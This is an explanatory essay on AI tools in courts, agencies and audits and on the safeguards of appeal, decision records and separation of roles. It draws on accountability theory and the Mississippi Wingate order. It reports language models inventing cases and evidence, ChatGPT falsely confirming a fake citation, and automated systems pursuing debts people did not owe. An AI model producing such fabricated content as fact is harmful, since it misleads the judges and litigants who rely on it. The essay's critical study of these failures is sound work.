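# AI in court, regulatory and audit decisions: appeal, records, separation of roles and accountability

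## What AI does in court, regulatory and audit decisions, and the three safeguards

Courts, government agencies and auditors make decisions that other people have to obey or rely on. In recent years, many of them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of that work. A program may select tax returns for an inspector to examine, summarize a case file for a judge, or draft a letter refusing a permit. An AI component is a model or automated program that supplies one part of a decision, whoever signs the result. Long before AI, institutions had three safeguards for catching decision-makers' mistakes: people can appeal to a different body, officials have to record how they decided, and the rules keep whoever prepares a decision apart from whoever checks it. These safeguards developed around human decision-makers, who can explain their decisions and be blamed for them. It is not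 obvious how effective the safeguards remain when a program does part of the work.

Nobody has a full count of how widely courts use AI. *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, a study by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the law reform body of the Australian state of Victoria, reports 160 AI tools in courts and tribunals around the world. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. According to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), the researchers approached 502 randomly selected judges in late 2025 and 112 replied, so the true share could be quite a bit higher or lower. Some judges would rather not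 discuss the subject. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026), which reports from a conference at Stanford, states that 10 to 12 per cent of 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County replied.

### Three kinds of decision

A judge settles a dispute between parties through adjudication, which means deciding a particular case by applying rules to facts after hearing those affected. Each party has read the other's case, and the loser has a motive to look for mistakes in the ruling.

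An agency's decision concerns one person or firm, and might settle a benefit, a licence or a tax bill. The agency usually gathers the facts, applies the rule and announces the result itself, often without a hearing. Agencies often make these decisions in very large numbers. A court or tribunal becomes involved only if somebody objects. The eleven appeals in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), for instance, contest notices about capital gains tax from the UK tax authority, HMRC, with about £15 million at stake.

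In an audit, an accountant from outside the company examines its accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture of its finances. Unlike a court ruling, the opinion doesn't order anyone to do anything, but lenders and investors act on it, and most of them never see the evidence behind it. It also has no losing party in the ordinary sense. If the auditor wrongly passes bad accounts, the managers don't want to complain, and the investors don't yet know that anything is wrong.

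### Where AI enters a decision

AI can be used at almost any point in a case, and the examples below run roughly from start to finish.

AI programs can select which cases get attention or who handles them. Poland's AI-powered system for allocating court cases has faced legal challenge over its opacity, its errors and the potential for manipulation, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's chapter *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*. AI can also summarise case documents. In the Evans case, Judge Christopher McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the parties' written arguments about which documents HMRC had to hand over. Scoring programs attach an estimate to a case or a person. Dutch prosecutors, for example, use Case Law Engine for an indication of how a case might end in court.

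Drafting and recommending give AI a more direct role in the outcome. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has made up his mind, in areas of law he knows well (Wu, 2026, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*). He also asks it to recommend questions for the lawyers before a hearing. In an agency, a program may recommend the result itself, such as refusing a claim, and an official then confirms it. A program can also make the decision itself. Australia's social security agency automated the detection and collection of supposed overpayments, and in many cases it pursued debts that people did not owe.

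Judges who have written rules on AI generally become stricter as it gets closer to deciding the outcome, but they set different limits. In an October 2026 speech, Sundaresh Menon, Chief Justice of Singapore, found the case for AI strongest in acquiring information, weaker in analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest in formulating a judge's reasons (Supreme Court of Singapore, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment*, 2026). The Quebec courts go further. Their guidelines allow a judge to use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text the judge has already written, but not to formulate the reasons for a decision (Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). Rodriguez's way of drafting would therefore break the Quebec guidelines.

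Any such ranking is difficult because a seemingly harmless summary that leaves out the decisive letter can settle a case as surely as a recommendation can. In ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, the South African technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck argues that a judge who uses AI to reconcile evidence has to check both what the program omitted and what it put in against the original records.

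### Rules, scores and language models

How easily anyone can check an AI component also depends on the kind of program. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), for judges in England and Wales, defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for performing tasks such as calculations and data analysis, which covers very different kinds of programs.

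In a fixed-rule program, people write the instructions in advance. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia uses one called Solution Explorer, which questions the parties about their dispute, classifies it and supplies the right information and forms. If the parties later cannot agree, a human tribunal member decides. A critic of a fixed-rule program can read the rule and say where it is wrong. If the rule is a bad one, though, the program will still apply it to everybody.

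A learned score comes from a statistical model that developers fit to past cases, rather than from a list of rules. The model turns the details of a new case into a number. An outsider can run the model again and get the same number without learning why those details produced it, and the company that sells the model may keep its workings secret. If the past cases reflect unequal treatment, the scores are likely to repeat it.

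Language models produce text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Singapore's courts and the company Harvey have developed a language-model tool to help people file and answer small claims. The characteristic fault of these models is hallucination, which is false content, such as an invented court case, presented as fact. In the South African case Mavundla v MEC, lawyers cited nine earlier cases, but only two existed. Judge E. Bezuidenhout then typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT and got a false confirmation that the case existed and was relevant. Asking a language model is therefore a poor way to check a citation, and somebody has to look the case up.

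### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is the usual starting point for defining accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, noticed that people used the word for almost anything good in government, and he proposed a narrow, testable meaning. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be, for example, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

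Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition, since some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens included it because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He counted fines and ruined careers as consequences, but also the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

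By this definition, transparency is only a precondition for accountability. A court that publishes a list of its AI tools gives the public useful information, but no particular person or body has to question the court about the list, and the court faces no consequences if its answers are poor.

An AI component fits the definition badly because, although a program can print an explanation, it has no career, property or office to lose. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems lack the legal personhood that an actor in Bovens's sense would need. The Quebec courts therefore make the judge answer for every error, whatever tool produced it. McNall accepted the same responsibility in Evans, writing, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." Such a statement is worth most when the person who signs it could have noticed the error.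 If nobody could have, there may be a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person fairly bears the blame or can be made to answer for it.

### Appeal, the decision record and separation of roles

An appeal is a challenge to a decision before a different body that can correct or replace it. It is meant to catch mistakes in a single result, such as a wrong fact, a misread rule or a document that nobody considered. Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks whether a public body acted lawfully but does not retake the decision. In both cases, the person harmed by the decision normally has to start the process, often by a deadline. The parties in Evans had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal.

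To appeal, a person must know that something went wrong and be able to say what. The Victorian Law Reform Commission names three circumstances in which AI could make this harder: people do not know that a program influenced the decision, they cannot find out how it reached its output, or no human oversees the decision. A British dispute illustrates the first. Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, saw patterns in HMRC's letters rejecting claims for research tax credits and suspected that software had played a part. He made a freedom-of-information request in December 2023, but HMRC disclosed whether it had used AI only after a tribunal ordered it to, according to Times of AI, citing the Financial Times. Appeals also miss some kinds of error, because people do not appeal against mistakes in their favour and few will contest a small sum, even when the same fault affects thousands of files.

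A decision record is an institution's record of a decision's inputs, steps, reasons and authors, kept so that someone else can check the decision later. A reviewer can use it to find a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence, or a justification invented afterwards. The decision-maker must create the record at the time of the decision, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. To be useful, the record must give the real reasons for the decision and, where a program took part, include the program's inputs and outputs.

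McNall's ruling is a useful example because he described how he prepared it, although he was not obliged to. He listed the five submissions he had considered, named the tool, and stated that he had used it mainly for summaries and never for legal research. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said the case suited this method because it was a procedural matter decided on paper, with no witness whose honesty he had to assess. The ruling does not include the summaries or the instructions he gave the program, so a reader has to trust his check. However, the original submissions still exist, and a higher tribunal could compare them with his reasons.

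Separation of roles means that different parties prepare, make, check and review a decision, so that no one approves their own work. It guards against self-interest and against people's tendency to miss their own mistakes. Legislators and heads of institutions set it up in advance through rules on who may do what. An auditor's independence from the company it audits is one example. The parties must be separate in fact, because two officials who read the same AI summary will probably make the same mistake, even if they have different job titles.

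English judges have separated some of these roles for AI and left others together. A position statement of October 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, makes a central steering group the only route for overseeing the development and deployment of AI tools, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Individual judges therefore do not have to vet the software. But the judge responsible for the case must review, verify and approve each output, and may be the same person who asked for it. The first check by someone else may come only on appeal.

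That review by the judge is a form of human oversight, a person's duty and actual ability to understand, override or stop an AI component. Its chief weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Menon warned of this over-reliance and of skills that fade when people stop practising them. How well a person can check the output depends largely on what they already know. When Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he knew the answer beforehand and could recognise a good one. A judge who asks for a summary of papers that no one else in the building has read is much less able to check it, although the tool saves the most time in such cases. A judge who is formally responsible for checking may also fail to do it. According to another judge, Yvonne Campos, in Saxena, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for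 signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted.

### A licence refusal from application to appeal

An imagined case shows how much the safeguards depend on one another. A woman applies to a city's licensing office for a licence to drive a taxi. Her forty-page file contains a letter from another city opening proceedings to withdraw an earlier licence, and a second letter, sent three months later, dropping them because the complaint concerned a different driver. The office's language model reduces the file to one page and leaves out the second letter. A scoring program takes the withdrawal proceedings as an input and returns "high risk". The official treats the worrying summary and score as two separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same omission. The model drafts a refusal on the ground that she is not a suitable person, and the official signs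 it.

Suppose first that she can appeal, but the office kept neither the summary nor the score. She does not know what counted against her, so she sends references from former employers. The tribunal has a signed letter stating a lawful ground and little reason to doubt the official.

If she has the record but the office reviews its own refusals, she can find the gap and write to point it out, but her letter goes back to the official who signed the refusal, or to a colleague who reads the same one-page summary and sees nothing wrong with it. If instead the office has a separate inspector but the law gives her no appeal, her chances depend on whether the inspector picks her file. An inspector who opens one file in fifty will most likely never see it.

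With all three safeguards in place, she reads the summary, notices that the second letter is missing and appeals. The tribunal reads the full forty-page file instead of the one-page summary, and it can grant the licence itself. On judicial review, a court would more likely set the refusal aside and send the application back to the office, which should not run it through the same program again. The tribunal can also ask the official why he did not open the file, which is the kind of question Bovens had in mind. But its ruling covers only one applicant. If the model tends to drop later letters from long files, other people have been refused for the same reason. Finding them and correcting the fault requires someone who has access to all the records and the authority to make the office change its software.

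## What institutions contribute to a judgement

A law professor who read the taxi applicant's forty-page file out of curiosity might conclude that she should have her licence. Even if his reasons were better than the tribunal's, the city would not have to act on them. If a member of the tribunal writes the same conclusion, the city has to issue the licence. The member holds an office, follows rules about what counts, has heard both sides, and can be overruled by a higher body. On this view, a judgement is an act that someone performs within an institution, so the professor has not judged the case, even if his reasoning is careful and his conclusion correct.

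When a program supplies part of a decision, the theory lets us ask which of the institution's contributions remain and whether people can replace the missing ones. These questions take the place of asking whether the program thinks or how often it is right.

### Parties, rules and office

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic account of what the parties contribute. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he compared ways of settling disputes and allocating burdens by how each lets the affected person take part. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Fuller concluded that a judge must be impartial and must listen, because otherwise there would be no point in arguing. If the judge decides on a ground unrelated to the parties' arguments,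 the hearing was a sham, even if the ground is a good one.

Fuller's standard reveals a fault that a check on results would miss. If the tribunal worked from the one-page summary and happened to grant the licence anyway, the result would be right, but the applicant's second letter would have played no part in it.

Fuller also required that laws be general, public, clear and prospective, and that officials follow the declared rules. People can plan their lives only if they know how officials will apply the rules. Meliniotis (2026) draws on these requirements in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, an article about construction disputes in the journal Amicus Curiae, and infers that law needs a human official, who can take criticism for departing from the rules and do better next time.

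Predictability alone does not obviously require a human judge. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them and can give advisory opinions before anyone acts. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the meaning of a statute's words, ought to welcome such a judge. A citizen who could find out in advance how the court would rule would have more certainty than human courts offer. But a model that misreads a statute the same way every time is also predictable, and the citizen would still need someone they could persuade that the reading is wrong.

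A judge's conclusion gets its force from the judge's office. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons illustrate this with an appellate judge on her way to lunch. A stranger who doesn't know she is a judge spits near her feet. He insults her as a person but doesn't affect her standing as a judge, because that depends on her role, its setting and other people's recognition of it. Tamez and Symons think judges keep this standing partly by giving reasons, and put it at risk when they rely on programs whose workings nobody can explain.

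If standing comes from an office, a program cannot acquire it through ability alone. But a legislature could try to give a program the office, so this part of the theory does not by itself rule out AI. The dispute is over whether a program could carry out the duties of the office.

### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement and denies that present programs can judge. A system reckons when it manipulates symbols with no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. To judge, it would have to be able to tell a thing from a description of it, care about the difference and act responsibly. The licensing office's scoring program only reckons when it returns "high risk" for an applicant with withdrawal proceedings in her file, even though the complaint concerned another driver.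 An official exercising judgement would worry that the description might not fit this woman, and would open the file.

Smith sees no path from current methods to judgement, though he does not claim that only humans could ever judge. He would allow reckoning systems only where people are ready to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data the systems use.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk replies that Smith's standard is an ideal that people often fail to meet. Even if humans are capable of judgement, it does not follow that a human should always take part in the decision. We would also need to know how often people exercise judgement, what happens when they do not, and whether a program's mistakes would be worse. Pamuk also doubts that anyone can sort tasks neatly into those that need judgement and those that need only reckoning. People once saw great feats of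 mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but stopped when machines could do the sums. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, might not accept Smith's distinction at all.

Pamuk's reply is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the official's mind alone. It is less of a problem for the institutional theory, because if officials often fail to exercise judgement, that is a reason to have safeguards that let other people notice. Smith's condition for using reckoning systems is a rule for institutions. Nobody could meet it literally with a learned score, since no official can vouch for every step of a statistical model. An office could meet a weaker version, which would allow AI in a decision if a named person answered for the inputs and for the choice to rely on the output.

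### Volokh's test by persuasion

The best-known case for AI judges, *Chief Justice Robots* by the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), argues that people should evaluate a program by its output, regardless of its method or whether it has a mind. Volokh proposes that the program compete against, for example, ten average performers in the same field. They all do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the machine's. Volokh considers a program good enough if it does at least as well as the average human, because the humans it would replace are also imperfect. A program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

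On questions of law, the panel would mark the opinions for persuasiveness. Volokh argues that experts who find the argument for a result persuasive have concluded that the result is correct. A program that could write winning briefs for either side could also write an opinion for each possible result and pick the most persuasive one. It would have to publish that opinion, because Volokh expects that nobody would trust a result given without reasons. In his account, courts would first use the program to interpret for witnesses, then to draft opinions. If judges kept adopting its drafts, they could let it decide cases, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner after coming to trust their work. Cheaper and quicker decisions would help people who cannot afford to litigate now.

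Judges may adopt a program's drafts because the drafts are good or because of automation bias, and the adoption rate looks the same in both cases. The blind contest is better evidence for promoting the program, as long as the panel reads the case file as well as the opinions. Otherwise, an opinion that leaves out the applicant's second letter could be very persuasive to a panel that has never seen the letter. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test, but agency disputes are often entirely about the facts.

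Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, also takes human performance as the benchmark. He relies on research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a program on the records of people arrested in New York City. In simulations, following the program instead of the judges reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. This is a strong argument for using AI to predict something that later events will confirm or refute. But no later event shows whether a woman was a "suitable person" to drive a taxi, so somebody has to decide what suitability requires and defend that decision to her.

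Even on its own terms, Volokh's proposal requires an institution around the AI. It needs an expert panel, protection against hacking and probably constitutional amendments.

### Results, rationales and the realist reply

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi grants that a program could write rulings identical to a human judge's, but he still rejects AI judges. He imagines a Martian who can predict a human judge's rulings word for word because it knows the position of every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" that predicts them equally well from statistical patterns in existing texts. Both become judges, and each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed this order, and the monster can say only that certain patterns of characters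 tend to occur together. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave, because neither has tried to show that he ought to pay.

The rulings contain good arguments, but the creatures did not base their decisions on them. Afrouzi argues that every AI system that works from correlations in data is in the monster's position, no matter how accurate it becomes. He does not object to the monster taking over an economist's market forecasts, because a forecast, unlike a court order, does not need to justify anything. His standard is deliberately low. He accepts "there is a rule that says so" as a basis for a decision, even if the rule is a bad one.

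Afrouzi's argument depends on the premise that a system built on correlations cannot act on a rule. Critics may answer that human reasoning is also just activity in the brain. Afrouzi replies that neurons should be compared with a computer's circuits, and that at the higher level people reason while programs only correlate. A defender of AI could propose changing the fact on which the program's stated reason depends and running the program again to see whether the result changes. Afrouzi could answer that the program has merely made another good prediction. The two sides would then disagree about what it means to follow a rule, which better benchmark scores would not settle.

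Afrouzi's argument permits a good deal of AI. Traffic lights and breathalysers are acceptable because the demand comes from the law and the device only supplies a fact. But a judge may not simply copy a payment order from a software package. If a person decides the case afresh, that person's reasons can make up for the missing rationale, but Afrouzi says the program's decision was then redundant. He also rejects limiting fresh human review to appeals, because every losing party could appeal on the ground that the decision had no rationale, and overworked reviewers might simply affirm the program's fluent text.

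The point about overwork is plausible, but probably not everyone would appeal. Meliniotis reports that in England's Online Civil Money Claims service, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. A debtor who can afford the instalments has little to gain by complaining that no one had a reason for setting them as they are.

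Human judges may not do much better than the monster. The legal realists, American scholars and judges active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that judges often reach a result first and find the legal reasons afterwards. Afrouzi replies that if human reasons were never the real basis of decisions, this would discredit human courts without justifying AI ones. He adds that people know the program's reasons are not the basis of its decisions, but can only suspect this of a human judge. He is less sure about juries, which give no reasons. He suggests that jurors decide facts rather than law, or that each juror has a reason that stays secret, but he admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

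An institutional theorist can answer the realists without claiming to know what the judge was thinking. Once a judge has signed a reason, the loser can attack it on appeal, and the next party with similar facts can cite it to the court. They can do so even if the judge thought of the reason after reaching the decision. But this answer also helps Volokh, because if reasons matter for what other people can do with them, then a program's reasons have some value too, provided that somebody has to stand by them in the next case.

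### Judges who can be judged and who persist

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judges on grounds that do not depend on rationales. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to face the same kind of decision themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members give no reasons but could one day be defendants. This explains why people might accept a verdict from a jury that they would not accept from a machine, which is the hardest case for Afrouzi's account.

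No surrounding institution could remove this objection to an AI that decides, because an appeal court can reverse a program's ruling but cannot put the program on trial. The objection has much less force against a program that prepares papers for a human who decides. Existing courts also fall short of the ideal, since an immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation. Afrouzi makes a related point against the claim that judges must belong to the community they judge, which is that colonial courts had judges who did not. Those courts show that outsiders can hold the office, though few people would recommend them as a model.

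The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* objects that after a model decides a case, its developer may retrain or replace it before the appeal is heard, whereas a human judge remains the same accountable person. The preprint argues that an obligation needs someone who continues to exist and to owe it. It draws a comparison with the feoffee to uses, a landholder in older English law who held property for somebody else's benefit. The Court of Chancery could hold him to this because it bound his conscience, not his office.

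A court could meet part of the objection by keeping a copy of the model and running it again. Others could then check the decision, though rerunning the model would not make anyone answerable for it. But human judges also retire or die before appeals are heard, and in those cases the court remains and the appeal goes ahead on their written reasons. Bovens allowed an organisation to be the actor that has to explain itself, so an agency that keeps the old model and accepts responsibility for its decisions can supply much of the missing continuity. It cannot supply a person who has to live with having sent someone to prison. Anyone who thinks this matters in its own right will keep at least the gravest decisions for humans, whatever the institution does.

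### Minimum conditions and the duty to defend an inference

Meliniotis argues that adjudication must meet two conditions. A human author must own the result and answer for it, and a court must be able to supervise the process. He treats wisdom and empathy as desirable but not essential. The same goes for written reasons, because parties to an arbitration can agree to do without them and English courts will usually still enforce the award. The author also need not be liable for damages. Judges are largely immune from such claims, but they put their names to their decisions and take professional criticism for them.

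Meliniotis applies the conditions to a construction contract in which both sides agree in advance to accept whatever an autonomous AI system decides. He rejects a possible defence of this clause, that it resembles one tying interest to the Bank of England's base rate, because the Bank publishes a fact and does not weigh rival claims. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce the advance promise but should enforce a settlement that the parties sign after seeing the system's answer, because people have then made a decision knowing the result.

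Meliniotis is even more worried about AI that assists a human decision-maker. A tribunal member with hundreds of pages to read and little time lets a program summarise the submissions, pick out the issues and draft the reasons. The summary then frames everything else the member reads. Over time, he argues, the member goes from writing decisions to editing them, and finally to just publishing them. A profession that has accepted this will find it hard to explain why a human still needs to sign the decision. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice, "simulated judgments", in which language models contribute to the opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Meliniotis worries that such control may be only formal.

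Meliniotis would therefore limit AI to clerical work and, at most, to helping express conclusions that the decision-maker has already reached. This nearly reverses Chief Justice Menon's ranking, which put acquiring information first and formulating reasons last. Judge Rodriguez, who decides before the AI drafts, could come within Meliniotis's limits, but Judge McNall's summaries would not. Menon and Meliniotis disagree about which stage of a case does the most to determine the outcome. Meliniotis has a point about summaries, but he supports his claim that decision-makers slide from author to publisher with a general observation about human psychology, not with evidence from tribunals. Human clerks have long summarised and drafted for judges, but a judge can question a clerk about what a summary leaves out, and different clerks leave out different things.

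*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a broader argument by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions, including the rule of law. Their argument covers predictive tools as well as language models, so it must also apply to the instalment calculator. It is hard to see what the calculator destroys while a debtor who objects can still go to a judge.

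In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI can make this harder. He cites the Dutch tax authority, where staff reviewed childcare benefit claims that a program had flagged as possible fraud. The staff had no information about why the claims were flagged, so they could not have defended how a family's details led to a suspicion of fraud.

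In the licensing case, the office could probably defend inferring that a driver is a risk because they lost an earlier licence for misconduct, but not because another city once opened proceedings and then dropped them. The office has to know what went into the score to know which inference it is relying on. Cofone's demand rules out a score that no one in the office can justify using, even if the score is usually right, but it still allows AI. It also partially answers Afrouzi, because the agency can adopt a rule about what a score is evidence of and defend that rule itself, which makes the score work more like a breathalyser reading.

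A defence of a decision is worth more if it comes from somebody who can answer follow-up questions and change the decision when the answers are poor. An agency may be tempted to have a language model write the defence as well. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the reasons given for decisions now that chatbots can simulate reasoning.

### Predictions for appeal, the record and separation of roles

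If the theory is right, language models should weaken judicial review more than a full appeal. A full appeal should still work because the second body hears the parties and reads the evidence for itself. Judicial review should work much less well because the reviewing body only checks whether the signed reasons make sense. A coherent refusal used to be some evidence that an official had studied the file, but a language model can produce one from a one-page summary.

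Fuller saw a further limit in adjudication, which he thought was badly suited to problems in which many interests are so closely connected that a change to one affects all the others. A faulty model is often a problem of this kind, because correcting it may change the results for thousands of people who take no part in the case.

The decision record should become more important with AI, and harder to keep properly. An official can fill a gap in the file from memory, but nobody can query a model that its developer has since replaced. The record therefore needs to include the model version and the documents the signing official opened, as well as the program's inputs and outputs. An explanation alone is not enough to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it, test alternatives or produce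 evidence against it. Stewart, who analysed 168 legal cases, counts opacity as one of five ways in which a challenge can fail, and finds that most reforms address only opacity.

Access to the system's workings may not help an ordinary applicant much. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both transparency and counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed their result, promise to empower people but leave them in problematic relationships of dependence. The applicant will probably need independent help to use even a complete record.

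On separation of roles, the theory predicts that the problems with a shared summary will spread beyond a single office. As Meliniotis points out, human biases differ from one judge to the next. Parties can also challenge an individual judge for a conflict of interest. But a widely used model has the same bias in every case, and if the agency and the tribunal both use it, they share that bias. Winter warns that a shift of power to advanced AI could threaten judicial independence. Whoever can retrain a court's model can change the court's future rulings without appointing or dismissing any judges. Control of the software is therefore a separate role, and the rules must keep it away from the parties and from any ministry that regularly appears in court.

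## The Mississippi court order drafted with AI

In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order blocking a state law. His law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, had prepared the order using AI. It named parties who were not in the case and cited evidence that nobody had filed. The case, Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, is a fair test of the three safeguards because all of them were available. Both sides had lawyers, the court kept a public file, and a higher court could overturn the order.

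Teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued in June 2025 over a new law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. They asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and the judge, Henry Wingate, granted both. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that typically lasts 28 days at most, until the judge can hold a full hearing. A preliminary injunction requires more proof and lasts until the case ends. The law's constitutionality is a separate question from how Wingate's chambers produced the orders.

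### The order of 20 July and its replacement

Wingate issued the restraining order on 20 July, almost four weeks after hearing the lawyers' arguments. The order listed eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the suit. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, they included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, and the order also named two state education officials whom nobody had sued. It misquoted the statute and cited declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who appear nowhere in the case. It also stated that the law had already ended programmes at three colleges. The appeal court later called those programmes "apparently fictitious", as quoted in PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge Kicked Off* (2026).

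These errors go beyond the usual invented precedent because they put false evidence in the draft on a point the judge had to decide. To get emergency relief, plaintiffs must show that they will suffer irreparable harm without it, and a list of programmes that the law has already ended is the kind of fact that would show it.

Lawyers on both sides noticed the mistakes, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order blocking* (2025). The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order two days after he issued it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object. He replaced it the next day. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reported that the new version still bore the date 20 July and that the original had disappeared from the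 public docket, the court's list of filings in the case. The state asked him to restore the original to the docket. He refused, and in an order of 1 August he called the errors "clerical".

The corrected order still cited a fictitious case, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, supposedly a 1974 decision of a federal appeals court. Two reporters at Mississippi Today, Taylor Vance and Devna Bose, pointed this out on 28 July, and the blog repeated it two days later with the full citation. On 18 August Wingate granted the preliminary injunction. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2025), he wrote that the court "generally incorporates by reference" the analysis in the restraining order. Cousins thus became part of the legal support for the injunction without appearing in its text.

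The injunction had other support. At a two-day hearing, three witnesses testified under oath for the plaintiffs and the state called none, so Wingate no longer needed the four missing declarants. But because he adopted his earlier analysis in full, a reader cannot tell how much of the injunction still depends on it.

### Wingate's explanation

The judge gave an explanation to a senator but not to the parties. On 6 October, Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Wingate a letter that listed the errors and asked whether AI had played a part (Grassley, 2025). Wingate replied fifteen days later, addressing his response to Robert Conrad, the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who was to pass it on to Grassley.

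In that letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this order was an early draft that had skipped the review and should never have reached the docket. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

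He also defended removing the original order because he thought it would confuse people and worried that litigants without lawyers might cite it in later cases. The docket entry recorded that he had replaced the order, the clerk's office had to keep a copy under its retention rules, and another copy was attached to one of the state's motions. The appeal court was more critical and thanked the state for supplying the original, "given that Judge Wingate kept it from public view". Both accounts are partly right, since anyone who knew which exhibit to open could find the original, but anyone who opened the entry for the order itself would find only the replacement. A notice marking the original as withdrawn would have addressed his worry about citations without removing the text from its docket entry.

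Wingate introduced two checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach a printout of every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The printouts should work well against fictitious cases, because a case that doesn't exist can't be printed, and they would have exposed Cousins. They don't help detect an invented plaintiff or declaration, so the second clerk has to compare the draft with the complaint and the evidence in the court's file.

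Neither measure quite fits the cause that Wingate gave. If somebody can docket a draft that has skipped review, an additional review could be skipped too. A better fix might be a rule that no order leaves chambers until the judge confirms that he has read the final version and seen the completed checks.

Wingate's account also does not explain the Cousins citation. It covers the draft of 20 July, but the replacement, which his chambers issued after the state's lawyers complained of serious errors, still cited the case. Either the replacement was also issued without review, or the reviewers missed the citation. Wingate did not mention Cousins in the letter, although the newspaper had reported it nearly three months earlier.

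### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. In August 2026 the three judges told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. At the hearing on 31 August, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

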